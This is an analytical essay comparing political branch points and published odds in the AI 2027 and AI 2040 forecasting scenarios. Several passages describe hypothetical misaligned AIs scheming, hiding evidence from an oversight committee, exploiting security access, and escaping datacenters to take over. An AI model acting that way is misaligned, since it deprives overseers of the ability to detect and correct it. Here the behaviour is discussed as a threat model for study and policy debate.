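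More games would narrow the range, but they would still only measure what players do. Someone who spends four hours on an AI crisis game has probably thought more about misalignment than the average cabinet member, which could make a slowdown more common in the game than in reality. Players also lose nothing by slowing down, whereas the executives and officials in AI 2027 would lose power. But players lose nothing by going to war either, and a war makes the game more exciting. It's hard to tell which of these effects is larger.

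The instructions can affect the outcome even more than the choice of players. In one variant of the AI Futures Project's game, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organizers expect. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. Another variant gave those qualities to China instead, while the American company and government behaved roughly as expected. China had little to offer a leading country that refused to stop, and the AIs won easily. The slowdown rate across the two games would be 50 percent, which would mostly reflect how the organizers described the President.

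### What the vote does to research speed

A vote for the slowdown replaces Agent-4, which has a research speed multiplier of 70, with Safer-1, which has a multiplier of 20. One month with Agent-4 produces as much progress in AI methods as 70 months without AI, while one month with Safer-1 produces as much as 20. For each month at the lower speed, OpenBrain therefore gives up 50 months of ordinary research, a little over four years.

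The merger with other American companies recovers some of this, because it gives OpenBrain two and a half times its previous share of the world's AI computing power. AI 2027 doesn't convert that into a research speed, but we can estimate it roughly. If speed rose in proportion to computing power, Safer-1's effective multiplier would be 50, and the monthly gap would shrink from 50 months of progress to 20. That assumption is generous, since doubling the number of experiments rarely doubles what researchers learn. If speed rose with the square root of computing power, the effective multiplier would be about 32 and the gap would be 38 months.

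These gaps can't simply be added up month after month. As AI 2027 explains in an appendix, faster research also reaches diminishing returns sooner. If ordinary research would run out of improvements after five to ten years, research with a multiplier of 100 would run out in 18 to 37 days. OpenBrain also replaces Safer-1 quickly. By January 2028, Safer-1's successor roughly matches Agent-4 as it was the previous October, so the vote sets the company back by about three months and superintelligence by four.

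That delay is small by the standards of the technical forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that human researchers alone would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, with an 80 percent interval of 2.3 to 380 years. The table shows how long the same work would take at the two multipliers. For simplicity, it holds each multiplier constant, although the multiplier rises over time in the forecast.

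| Work needed, in years of human-only research | Time at 70 times normal speed | Time at 20 times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (low end) | 12 days | 6 weeks |
| 19 (central estimate) | 3 months | 11 months |
| 380 (high end) | 5 years | 19 years |

Moving from 70 to 20 makes everything take 3.5 times as long. Even if the committee voted to race, OpenBrain would face the same delay if the work needed 67 years of human research, which is well within the interval, instead of 19. The work would take 165 times as long at the high end of the interval as at the low end.

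Much smaller technical disagreements can also match the effect of the vote. For the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, the team's simulation gave 0.3 years, while four FutureSearch forecasters together gave 0.55. That three-month difference is about as long as the slowdown sets OpenBrain back. The model the team adopted in December 2025 moved the forecast date of full coding automation by at least three years, nine times the four-month delay in the story.

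The committee vote matters much less than the technical estimates for predicting when superintelligence will arrive, but it matters more for the race with China. If AI research proves harder than expected, OpenBrain and DeepCent will probably both slow down, whereas the vote slows only OpenBrain. A three-month setback is enough to erase a two-month lead. The vote also determines which AI helps design the next one, and the multiplier doesn't measure whether that AI can be trusted.

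## Where do other AI scenarios put their political branch points?

AI 2027 branches on a committee vote. Other scenarios branch at a different moment, give the decision to someone else, or don't branch at all. The most useful comparison is AI 2040, which is by largely the same team. It gives the choice to an American president, offers five options instead of two, and publishes odds on most of them.

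### One line and no fork

Kokotajlo's first well-known scenario, the 2021 blog post *What 2026 Looks Like*, follows a single course of events year by year, with no branches. He meant to continue it to AGI but lost his nerve and stopped at 2026. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), an essay on AI 2040, Scott Alexander credits Kokotajlo with "eerie accuracy" for 2021 to 2025.

A single storyline still contains political guesses. If the writer has Congress do nothing about AI in a given year, the writer has picked one of several things Congress could have done, without showing the reader that there was a choice. Leaving such choices unmarked probably does little harm in a story that ends in 2026, while AI is still mostly a product people buy, but it would do much more harm in a story that continued to superintelligence, where one decision could settle who is in control. By stopping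 when he did, Kokotajlo avoided most of the political decisions that AI 2027 later had to depict.

### Politics as a starting condition

The AI 2030 scenarios from the UK's Government Office for Science also have no branch point. They describe five possible worlds that differ in factors such as how capable AI has become, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries get along. A reader can compare a world in which governments cooperate with one in which they don't, but neither world includes a point at which governments decide whether to cooperate.

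The Centre for Future Generations used morphological analysis, a standard method in futures research, to help choose its five scenarios. The analyst lists the most important factors and the values each could take, then looks at the combinations. For example, if AI progress could stall, continue steadily or explode, and the best systems could belong to one company, one government or many of each, there are nine combinations. A third factor with three values would make 27. The analyst discards contradictory combinations and keeps a handful that differ a lot from one another.

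Those values are only an illustration. The Centre's scenarios include a plateau in AI's abilities, a consolidation of corporate power, competition between countries, and a rapid takeoff driven by AI that improves itself. The Centre also consulted experts when selecting the scenarios.

This procedure doesn't measure how likely each combination is. It can include an improbable combination simply because it differs from the others. Dividing a grid into nine cells doesn't give each cell a one-in-nine chance, and publishing five scenarios doesn't give each a 20 percent chance.

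In the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, political events come before the forks. Rising geopolitical tension and economic uncertainty put investors off, and private money for huge new training facilities dries up. Politics therefore helps determine how many giant training runs anyone can afford, but no government can decide the fork in "Plateau", which depends on whether the training run works.

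### A vote that may not be enough

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* changes AI 2027 in two ways: it makes OpenBrain's ability to shut down Agent-4 doubtful, and it gives the company two close American rivals. Because of the first change, the outcome of a vote to slow down depends partly on what the AI does and not only on what people decide.

The extra rivals also make a single vote less important. If each of the three leading companies independently had an even chance of slowing down, all three would slow down only one time in eight. Real companies would react to one another, which could raise or lower those odds. One company's pause might embarrass the others into joining, or give them a reason to hurry. AI 2027 avoids most of this problem by giving OpenBrain a large lead over its American rivals and having the President merge the other American projects into it.

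### Five options for one president

The AI Futures Project published AI 2040 in July 2026. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, the ninety-page scenario had six authors, and Thomas Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content. In the scenario, companies would fully automate AI research in 2030 if governments didn't act. When the project began, Larsen gave about even odds that AI would progress at least that fast.

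In the scenario, Congress passes an AI transparency law in 2027, but it doesn't change much. By 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and in 2029 the president has to choose one of five paths. The scenario describes one at length and the other four as short alternatives.

- **Plan D** is to keep racing. The president promises light regulation, and superintelligence arrives about a year after AI takes over coding.
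- **Plan C** spends a few months of America's lead on safety. The leading company pauses for a while, but its competitors catch up, China closes in, and the race resumes.
- **Plan B** adds sabotage. The government merges the main American projects into one that the president ultimately controls, and attacks China's AI program to gain time. By 2031 the president faces a choice between handing control to AI systems and moving toward war.
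- **Plan S** shuts down the development of more capable AI everywhere. "We do not need to build god," the president says, and China agrees to a moratorium. Existing models stay in use.
- **Plan A**, the one the team recommends, slows development through an agreement that the United States and China can both check.

Much of the difference between these five policies comes from one American decision, whether to let China verify that the United States is keeping its side of a bargain. Kokotajlo explained this in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the short versions of Plans B, C and D, the United States refuses verification, which China finds unacceptable, so there is no deal. In Plan A, the United States lets inspectors in and China signs.

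AI 2040 gives a cause for its political branch point, so a reader can dispute whether China would sign an agreement if its inspectors could enter American datacenters, and whether an American president would ever allow those inspections. AI 2027 gives no such cause for its two votes.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post thought the list lacked an obvious option, in which the government takes over the AI companies. The commenter argued that AI companies are unpopular, that the legal powers already exist, and that a candidate offering the simplest and most drastic answer could outdo everyone else in an election about AI. Plan B includes something close to a takeover but combines it with sabotage of China, whereas the commenter's version could go with a shutdown, a race or a treaty. Five options let the authors show more than two would, but they still decide which combinations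 the reader sees.

### Wise Americans, believable Chinese

Alexander writes in his essay that America is wise "by narrative fiat" in the main story, while "our rivals still have to behave in believable ways". So the writers stipulate the American decision in 2029 and try to forecast the Chinese reply.

The team spent a lot of time on China's reply. In the story, Chinese leaders share the Americans' worries about job losses, social disruption and AI that nobody can control. They also fear what the United States would do to them if it reached superintelligence first. Because China is behind, it gains from an agreement that holds both sides at the same level. American companies have to publish their research methods, which is a large concession, and in return the United States keeps its lead in computing power.

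Kokotajlo was more hesitant about this in the 80,000 Hours interview than the story might suggest. He thought Chinese leaders probably didn't take loss of control very seriously at the time and believed they would win in the long run. As long as they held both views, they wouldn't want a deal. He could imagine them changing their minds after a frightening incident, or after realizing that China's chip shortage would keep it behind until it was too late.

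When asked which country was less likely to want a deal, he said probably the United States, though he had no strong opinion. Americans may be more likely to worry about losing control of AI, but a country in the lead finds it easier to believe that everything is fine. If he is right, the authors stipulated the decision they would have had the most trouble defending as a prediction.

AI 2040 is a recommendation, so it can reasonably describe a plan without estimating the chance that anyone will adopt it. But the president's good judgment in the scenario is not evidence of how a real president would behave.

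The president in AI 2040 also acts before a disaster, which is unusually early by the standards of the team's own tabletop exercises. The team had run about 100 games by July 2026. In quite a few, though still a minority, the American and Chinese players agreed to shut down AI development, usually after a superintelligent system had escaped or turned against people, when it was too late. About four games ended with most of the world's datacenters off, one or both governments running a small secret project, and a rogue AI hiding on scattered laptops. A scenario based on the games that ended in a shutdown would usually put the leaders' decision after the disaster.

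The team has also run about ten games that begin with both governments already in informal agreement on something like Plan A. These have gone much better on average, though not always well. In one, the countries limited computing power without making research public, and made little progress on alignment. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Because the organizers assume an agreement from the start, these games can test whether it would survive but not whether governments would reach it.

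Alexander and Kokotajlo differ on how much of the rest the authors stipulated. Alexander's essay has America making only good choices, while Kokotajlo said that everything in the story except the main recommendations is a prediction. The story's citizen's dividend, which pays people from the proceeds of AI, supports Kokotajlo's version. According to Hamamoto, Americans receive $45,000 each in 2032 while people abroad receive an average of $1,200. The authors call the gap "a concession to political reality", and Kokotajlo said he would want foreigners to get more. Readers need a separate supplement to find out which decisions in the story are recommendations and which are predictions.

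### An agreement between countries that don't trust each other

The deal begins with an inventory of AI chips. Companies that have bought more than the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, must declare them. That many would cost about $100 million. Suppliers declare their sales, analysts compare the two lists, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. By the end of 2029, each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its AI computing power.

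Meanwhile, all new training stops. Companies can keep running existing models for customers, and inspectors install devices to check that the machines running them aren't used for training. Most other countries join what becomes known as the Consortium during the year. Training resumes in 2030 in new datacenters whose activity anyone can inspect. Progress continues until AI matches the top human experts in 2035, then pauses while researchers work on alignment. The careful move to superintelligence starts in 2040.

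An obvious worry is that a government could use the hidden 1 percent of chips for a secret project. Kokotajlo replies that people who fear a secret project should fear an open race even more. If a government could reach superintelligence in two years with 1 percent of the chips, the large companies could presumably do it in a few months with the rest. If AI research needs enormous computing power, a secret project will be slow and the deal will have time to work. This is a good argument for preferring the deal to a race, but a weaker one for the deal's safety, since a small project might make much of its progress by copying the published research.

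The agreement also needs a penalty for breaking it, so each country builds its new datacenters where the other could disable them. In the story, American ones go to Mongolia and Chinese ones to Canada, although Kokotajlo said other countries would do. The chips may also need regular codes from the rival country to keep working. If the agreement collapses, each side can destroy the computing power the other has added since the agreement began, ideally without killing anyone. The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction.

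### More political choices after the first

Whether anybody would carry out that threat is another political question. The interviewer put Tom Davidson's objection to Kokotajlo: a country that destroys its rival's datacenters must expect to lose its own. As the economy comes to depend on AI, that loss would become very damaging. A government might therefore break the agreement and bet that nobody would dare respond.

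Kokotajlo accepted that this could happen and described how. A few years into the deal, a new American president favors faster AI, and companies claim to have found a safe route to superintelligence. Other governments doubt this claim but aren't frightened enough to wreck their economies over it. The United States calls their bluff, and everyone hopes the companies are right. He argued that even this would be better than the current race, because researchers would have had several more years to work on safety.

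He was comfortable leaving disputes like this to diplomacy. Each country regulates its own companies, sees what the others are doing, and complains, bargains or threatens when something alarms it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that this is only half of an agreement, because the plan has plenty of detail on making computing power visible and destroying it, but almost none on how governments would decide whether to permit a particular use of it.

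I don't think the objection makes the plan unworkable, since many real agreements begin with inspection and leave the hard cases to later talks. But it does show that the political branch points in AI 2040 continue after the largest choice, in 2029. Regulators then have to get a long series of smaller choices right, through at least two more presidential elections before 2040. The team's top concern is that regulators will approve a dangerous system by mistake, and its second is that the deal will break down. The scenario includes a short side branch on the first concern and another on a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric power station.

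The team's preference for Plan A over Plan S also depends on a political guess about how long a shutdown would last. The team is sympathetic to a complete shutdown and thinks it might turn out better, but worries that it would collapse within about a decade and leave the world racing again with less alignment research done. Kokotajlo said he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced that shutdown deals could last for decades.

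### The odds on each plan

Unlike AI 2027, AI 2040 comes with odds for the choice at its branch point. Lifland wrote a supplement comparing the plans, and five of the authors estimated how likely each was to happen. The table shows the figures as Hamamoto reported them in October 2026. The supplement splits Plan C into C+, in which the government imposes a slowdown on American companies, and C, in which the leading company slows down by itself. The last two columns are Lifland's own estimates of what would follow if the country tried each plan from early 2029.

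| Plan | Chance that it happens (range across five authors) | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: leading company slows down | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |
| S: shut it all down | Included in "Other" | Not given | Not given |

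Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

All five authors think Plan D, a full-speed race, is the most likely plan. Larsen gives it 50 percent, Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean 30 each, Ryan Greenblatt 28 and Lifland 25, so four of the five think the country will probably do something else. The supplement also widens Plan D's lead by separating C from C+, which the main story treats as one plan. Their combined chance could be anywhere from 18 to 45 percent, and for some authors it might match or beat Plan D.

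The authors disagree more about the consequences of a race than about its likelihood. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan D range from 10 percent for Kokotajlo to 55 percent for Greenblatt. Even if they knew what the president would do in 2029, those two would still be far from agreeing on the outcome.

The columns are easy to mix up. Hamamoto's guide first presented 42 percent as the team's estimate of Plan A's chance of success, which he later corrected. That figure assumes the country has already adopted the plan. Multiplying it by the chance of adoption gives a chance of about 1 to 6 percent that the country both adopts Plan A and reaches a great future. The published story is only one version of that success, so its probability must be lower still.

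### Two figures for Plan A

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo put the authors' range for the odds of Plan A at "something like 5% and 20%". Hamamoto gives a range of 3% to 15%.

The 5–20 percent range comes from a conversation on July 27 or 28, 2026, in which Kokotajlo recalled the "quick numbers" in a supplement. It describes the whole group of authors and covers Plan A "or something like it". The 3–15 percent range is Hamamoto's reading of the written supplement three months later. Hamamoto lists each author's odds for Plan D but only the range for Plan A, so neither source gives Kokotajlo's own figure for Plan A.

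The change might look like a loss of confidence between July and October, but neither source reports that Kokotajlo or anyone else revised an estimate. The team was still updating its supplements in September, so a revision is possible. A simpler explanation is that he misremembered slightly or had a looser definition in mind. He was also a little too rosy about another number in the same interview, when he recalled about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe under Plan A. According to Hamamoto, the authors' written estimates imply a 19 to 30 percent chance of an AI takeover. (The two may not be quite the same thing, since he could have meant something narrower by catastrophe.)

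The written range is the better one to quote, but the choice makes little difference to the main conclusion, because even 20 percent is below the lowest estimate for Plan D.

Kokotajlo changed his mind about the order of events. In the story, serious regulation at home comes only after the deal with China, but he told 80,000 Hours that he now wished the United States had regulated its own companies first and then asked China to match it. Feedback from several people had persuaded him, and he was sympathetic to a complaint from Richard Ngo, another critic, that the scenario gives too much weight to the idea that America can't act alone. Kokotajlo thought China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already made some sacrifices. He also argued that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, which copy much of their work.

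His other reason was that the branch point might come too late. He gave even odds that companies would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, but the president in AI 2040 doesn't choose until 2029.

Starting with domestic regulation would also make the branches harder to separate. A country that regulates its own companies in 2027 and signs a treaty in 2029 begins with Plan C+ and ends with Plan A. The table lists these plans as alternatives, so whoever assigns the odds has to decide where such a country belongs.

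### What the numbers add to AI 2027's endings

AI 2040 reuses both endings of AI 2027. It refers readers to the race ending for Plan D and the slowdown ending for Plan C, because its authors expect events to unfold similarly from there. The odds on those plans are therefore the closest thing to published odds on the two endings.

These estimates suggest that the endings are far from equally likely. Lifland gives Plan D the lowest chance of the five authors, but his figures still put the chance of a race that ends in an AI takeover at about 19 percent (25 percent times 75 percent). Even if he gave C and C+ the highest odds that any author gave them, the chance of a slowdown that leads to a great future would be only about 10 percent. The gap would be larger for authors who think a race is likelier or expect it to go worse.

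They also show how much AI 2027 left out. Its committee can only race or slow down, and a reader could easily take these for the only possibilities. Each of the five authors gives at least 3 percent to Plan A, a negotiated slowdown, and at least 8 percent to Plan B, a campaign of sabotage. Together that is at least 11 percent, before counting a shutdown or anything else under "Other".

AI 2040 estimates what the country would do from 2029, whatever the evidence looked like by then. Its odds aren't for the October 2027 vote, in which the committee is reacting to one leaked memo. A worrying memo might make a slowdown much more likely than the table implies. The numbers are also judgments by people who had just spent a year writing a case for Plan A. But they do show that AI 2040 rates its longest and most detailed branch as one of the least likely, which readers couldn't have worked out from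 its length.

### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | What splits the story | Who or what decides | Odds on the branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | No split | Nobody | None |
| UK AI 2030 scenarios | No split; five separate worlds | Nobody | None |
| "Plateau", from the Centre for Future Generations | Whether one enormous training run succeeds | A technical fact | None |
| AI 2027 | A vote on a suspect AI system in October 2027 | A committee of company and government officials | None in the story |
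| *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* | Departs from AI 2027 over whether OpenBrain can shut down Agent-4 | The company and the AI itself | None |
| AI 2040 | The American response to AI in 2029 | The president, with China's agreement for Plans A and S | A range for each plan except S |

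## What can a two-way split tell us about the odds?

The race ending is one of two full-length endings in AI 2027, but that doesn't give it a 50% chance of happening. Adding a third ending, in which China takes the lead for good, would reduce the race ending's share of the endings from a half to a third without making a race any less likely.

The length of a branch doesn't indicate how likely it is either, since AI 2040 gives the most space to one of its least likely plans. A reader can infer only that the authors found both outcomes of the vote believable enough to build a story on, which would fit a 10 percent chance of a slowdown as well as a 50 percent chance.

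Two AI 2027 authors, Kokotajlo and Alexander, gave odds on a related question when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed them about the scenario around the time of its release. Kokotajlo put his p(doom), an informal term for the chance that AI leads to a catastrophe such as human extinction, at about 70 percent, and Alexander put his at about 20 percent.

Kokotajlo's 70 percent is his overall chance of doom, and his odds for the race ending could be different because a race could turn out well and a slowdown could fail. Suppose the chance of doom is 90 percent after racing and 40 percent after slowing down. An overall figure of 70 percent then implies a 40 percent chance of a slowdown. If the chance of doom after slowing down is 65 percent instead, and the chance after racing is still 90 percent, the same 70 percent implies an 80 percent chance of a slowdown.

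### The chance of reaching the vote

The committee can vote on Agent-4 only if several other things happen first. The numbers in this table are invented, and each chance assumes the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone catches the misalignment | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| The memo leaks | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| The White House sets up a committee | 0.5 | 0.15 |
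| The committee votes to slow down | 0.4 | 0.06 |

Someone who believes these numbers gives the committee a 40 percent chance of slowing down once it meets, but gives the whole sequence that ends in a slowdown only a 6 percent chance. The sequence that ends in a vote to continue gets 9 percent. In the other 85 percent of cases the committee never votes, so neither ending can begin as written.

The table's numbers also apply only if OpenBrain has Agent-4 by September 2027. Alexander told Patel that he saw only about a 20 percent chance of events moving as fast as they do in the scenario. If he also accepted the invented numbers, he would give the slowdown vote about a 1 percent chance of happening on schedule. A similar vote could still happen later in a slower future.

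### Other routes to a slowdown

Six percent is not the overall chance of a slowdown, because one could also happen if Congress passed a law, a court issued an order, governments signed a treaty, or the company paused on its own. To count these routes, we can ask, for each point where events might leave the path, how often a slowdown would happen anyway. These numbers are also invented.

| What happens | Chance | Chance of a slowdown from there | Contribution |
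|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody catches the misalignment | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Someone catches it, but the memo doesn't leak | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| The memo leaks, but there is no committee | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| The committee votes to slow down | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.060 |
| The committee votes to continue | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.204 |

The rows don't overlap, so we can add their probabilities. The total chance of a slowdown is about 20 percent, more than three times the chance of the one route in the story.

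The first row affects the total most because half of all cases fall there. If the chance of a slowdown in that row were 30 percent instead of 10, the total would rise by 10 percentage points. Raising the committee's chance of voting to slow down from 40 to 60 percent would add less than 3 points. So two people who agree about the committee can still give very different odds of a slowdown if they disagree about what governments would do without a memo.

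AI 2027 says little about that question, although its footnote about the scheming going uncaught implies that the first row deserves a lot of weight. Alexander describes one possibility in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, where he expects hacking by AI to frighten people before biological weapons do. If AI masters cyberwarfare, he writes, "there will be intense pressure for government to step in". That pressure wouldn't depend on anyone catching Agent-4.

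Agent-4 could also give itself away by trying to escape from its datacenters. AI 2027 says in another footnote that a misaligned AI probably wouldn't try this, since humans would eventually notice, but it acknowledges that this could be wrong and lists reasons an AI might try anyway. An escape would give officials much stronger evidence than a memo of ambiguous test results.

OpenBrain makes an earlier choice about whether to tell the President about its automated research. Kokotajlo told Patel that the company could probably hide this research from the President if it wanted to. A company that did so might end up with no government oversight at all or, if the President found out, with a much harsher crackdown than a divided committee would order.

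The number in the last row of the table is small because, after the race vote in AI 2027, Agent-5 understands which evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure that "such evidence never appears". A reader who doubts that an AI could control the evidence so completely should use a higher number.

### Why a modal story leaves politics out

AI 2027 invites readers to write their own scenarios, branching off wherever they think the story first goes wrong. A writer called Yitzi did so in *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, where a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade.

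In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a blog post from the weeks after publication, the team replied that this could happen. In their example, a crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30 percent chance, so the story leaves them out. Lifland later described the same problem on AXRP.

If the three shocks are independent, the chance that none happens is 34 percent and the chance of at least one is 66 percent. The calm story is still the most likely single story, because the chance of one particular shock without the other two is only about 15 percent. Yitzi's version, with all three, has a chance of less than 3 percent.

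For the same reason, the absence of a law, a treaty or a court order from AI 2027 is only weak evidence that its authors thought governments would do nothing.

### Does a 6–4 vote mean a close call?

The committee splits 6–4 in both endings, which could give the impression that the vote might easily have gone either way. A simple model shows how little the matching margins imply. Suppose there are ten members, and each independently favors slowing down with the same chance, p. There are 210 ways to pick the six members who make up the majority, so the chances of the two results are:

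- 6–4 to slow down: 210 × p⁶ × (1 − p)⁴
- 6–4 to continue: 210 × p⁴ × (1 − p)⁶

The probability of a 6–4 vote to slow down divided by that of a 6–4 vote to continue is (p/(1 − p))², where p is each member's chance of favoring a slowdown. If p is 50 percent, the two results are equally likely. If p is 40 percent, the ratio is 0.44, with an 11 percent chance of a 6–4 vote to slow down and a 25 percent chance of a 6–4 vote to continue.

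Counting every possible margin makes the difference larger.

| Chance that each member favors slowing down | Majority to slow down | Tie | Majority to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 25% | 38% |
| 40% | 17% | 20% | 63% |
| 30% | 5% | 10% | 85% |

A slight lean among the members becomes a strong lean in the committee's decision. A tie would probably favor racing too, because Agent-4 is already running and stopping it takes a majority. If so, and if each member has a 40 percent chance of voting to stop, OpenBrain would carry on about five times out of six.

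However, real committee members wouldn't decide independently. Kokotajlo described this committee to Patel as a bargain between two sides that could hurt each other. The White House could threaten to take control of the company, and the CEO could threaten to fight back in court and in public. Some members are the President's appointees, and others are "the CEO and his people".

Suppose four of the ten members always vote as the White House wants, and the other six each have an independent 40 percent chance of favoring a slowdown. If the White House wants to slow down, it needs only two of the six for a majority, which it gets 77 percent of the time. If it wants to continue, a slowdown needs all six, which happens less than 1 percent of the time. In that case, a forecaster should put most of their effort into predicting what the White House will want.

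Shared evidence has a similar effect. All the members hear the same briefing, which an appendix to AI 2027 describes. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception, and tests on deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain's training wouldn't reliably remove scheming. The other side answers that the probes often raise false alarms. If one member finds that answer convincing, others probably will too.

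Suppose there is an even chance that the briefing is persuasive. If it is, each member has a 70 percent chance of favoring a slowdown, and if it isn't, each has a 10 percent chance. Each member's average chance is still 40 percent, but the chance that a majority favors a slowdown rises from 17 percent to 42 percent.

The close votes also become misleading. In this version, a 6–4 vote to slow down is about four times as likely as a 6–4 vote to continue, even though the committee is still more likely to continue overall. When the briefing fails to persuade, nearly everyone votes to continue, so the result isn't close. Even if the authors had meant the margins as evidence, a reader would need to know how the members influence one another before drawing any conclusion from the margins.

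### Critics on both sides

Max Harms, who wrote MIRI's response to AI 2027, thought the slowdown ending was far too optimistic. According to the team's replies, he also expected the public not to take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models, and thought it was a mistake to expect basically sane, predictable AI policy from the Trump administration. If he is right, the backlash and the committee, which come before the vote, are also optimistic.

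The team answered that the administration's policies vary wildly in quality, but that it wasn't totally immune to good advice, since it had recently moved against selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China. They added that OpenAI's net approval rating was already −24. The approval rating is the stronger point because it bears directly on whether an AI company could face a backlash. One decision about chip exports is weak evidence of how officials would handle a suspect AI.

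Harms still allowed for political events outside the story. He called the scenario "unrealistically smooth" and listed firm regulation, along with civilizational collapse, among the kinds of events that could disrupt it. Partly for that reason, he thought the single most likely story had humans losing control at the end of 2027, but that a median story would put this in 2030 or 2031. This is consistent with finding the slowdown ending far-fetched, because regulation might arrive by another route.

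Other critics thought AI 2027 underrated governments. *Review: AI 2027*, published in Inference Magazine, objected to the "jubilant" committee of the race ending and to the President's refusal to negotiate. It argued that great powers fear anything that could undermine nuclear deterrence, including their own apparent advantage, and would want to verify each other's capabilities. It also doubted that allies would be kept uninformed, because companies have to sell their best models to pay for research. If so, many governments would recognize the danger earlier and have longer to respond.

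The reviewer found the scenario less frightening because its bad outcomes depended on irresponsible leaders. But the reviewer also admits that it is hard to specify what a responsible leader should do, and that "responsible action and irresponsible action look quite similar" from a distance. That weakens the objection when applied to the October vote, because sensible people could vote to continue given inconclusive evidence and a rival two months behind. The objection is stronger against the President's later decision to seek victory over China at the risk of nuclear war.

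Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued that progress would slow naturally as AI became more important, partly because of a public backlash. The team replied that the effect was real but would come too late, since most of the progress in their story happens out of public view and takes only about a year. Leicht had anticipated this answer, arguing that companies can't stay out of public view because they need visible, successful products to justify the enormous investment. The team thought private demonstrations would satisfy investors for a year.

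The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained also expected more public anger, especially about AI systems that can hack on their own. The team stood by its forecast that only 4 percent of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll. They noted that the poll is hard to move and that climate change had scored 1 percent the month before. In the story the figure reaches 20 percent, but only after the leak. By the team's numbers, public pressure depends heavily on whether the secret gets out, so the leak matters more than its single paragraph in the story would suggest.

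### Missing endings

*LessDoom*, a response posted the day after AI 2027 came out, objected that the scenario left out the main downside of slowing down, and called for an ending in which the United States slows down alone and the Chinese labs win. The objection is a little too strong, because OpenBrain does lose its lead in the slowdown ending. But it regains the lead by absorbing its American rivals' computing power, so the scenario never shows a slowdown that leaves China in front. Kokotajlo told Patel that slowing down unilaterally and letting China take the lead would also be "a terrible future".

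Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a different objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argued that the leading AI gains godlike powers in the story while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same, even though the pessimistic version of that world has cures for cancer and aging by 2029. Buterin agreed that many of his proposed defenses would be unrealistic to deploy quickly today, but replied that AI 2027 isn't set in today's world. If he is right, the October vote matters less than the story implies, because humans could survive a vote to race.

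Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked why Agent-4 lets the committee cut off its shared memory in the slowdown ending, when it handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity and could read the discussions about its own misalignment. In the exchange the team published, Kokotajlo called this a good objection that he had already considered. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 noticed, and said that an escape would have been very risky. He added that readers who think Agent-4 could talk its way out of trouble, as it does in the race ending, can treat this as an objection to the slowdown ending.

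Kokotajlo accepts much of what Harms said. He told Patel that a lot has to go right for a good future, and that "we depict it all going mostly right in one ending of our story". In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, he described the slowdown ending as a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for. Kokotajlo and his co-authors defend their assumptions about speed and secrecy much more firmly than the idea that slowing down in October would work.

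### A response, a slowdown and a good outcome

Much of this argument is hard to follow because it mixes three claims: that governments will respond, that their response will slow AI down, and that a slowdown will lead to a good outcome. The Inference review mostly disputes pessimism about the first two, while Harms doubts the third most.

Governments respond in both endings of AI 2027, but nothing they do before the October vote slows Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, Congress also approves payments for displaced workers, which help them without affecting research.

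A government response can even speed AI up. Kokotajlo told Patel that the company in the story deliberately alarms the President so that he will cut red tape and perhaps slow its competitors. Alexander added that government interest begins with AI's hacking abilities and gradually draws the companies closer to the national security agencies. The pressure to "step in" that he predicts could therefore lead to either a pause or a well-funded race.

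Slowing down doesn't guarantee that anyone uses the time well. Kokotajlo said he once hoped that a responsible company would get ahead and spend its lead on safety, but he had become disillusioned. He thought that even with a lead of three to six months, the company would by default continue without any serious change of direction. Alexander's 20 percent covers only doom, and he said the 80 percent in which humanity survives includes many futures he would be unhappy with, such as rule by a small group.

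Another set of invented numbers shows how the three claims combine. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that governments respond, a 25 percent chance that the response slows AI, and a 30 percent chance that the slowdown ends well. The chance of a slowdown is then 20 percent, and the chance of a slowdown that ends well is 6 percent. Proof that governments were certain to respond would raise that last figure only to 7.5 percent, while evidence that slowdowns usually end well could raise it much more.

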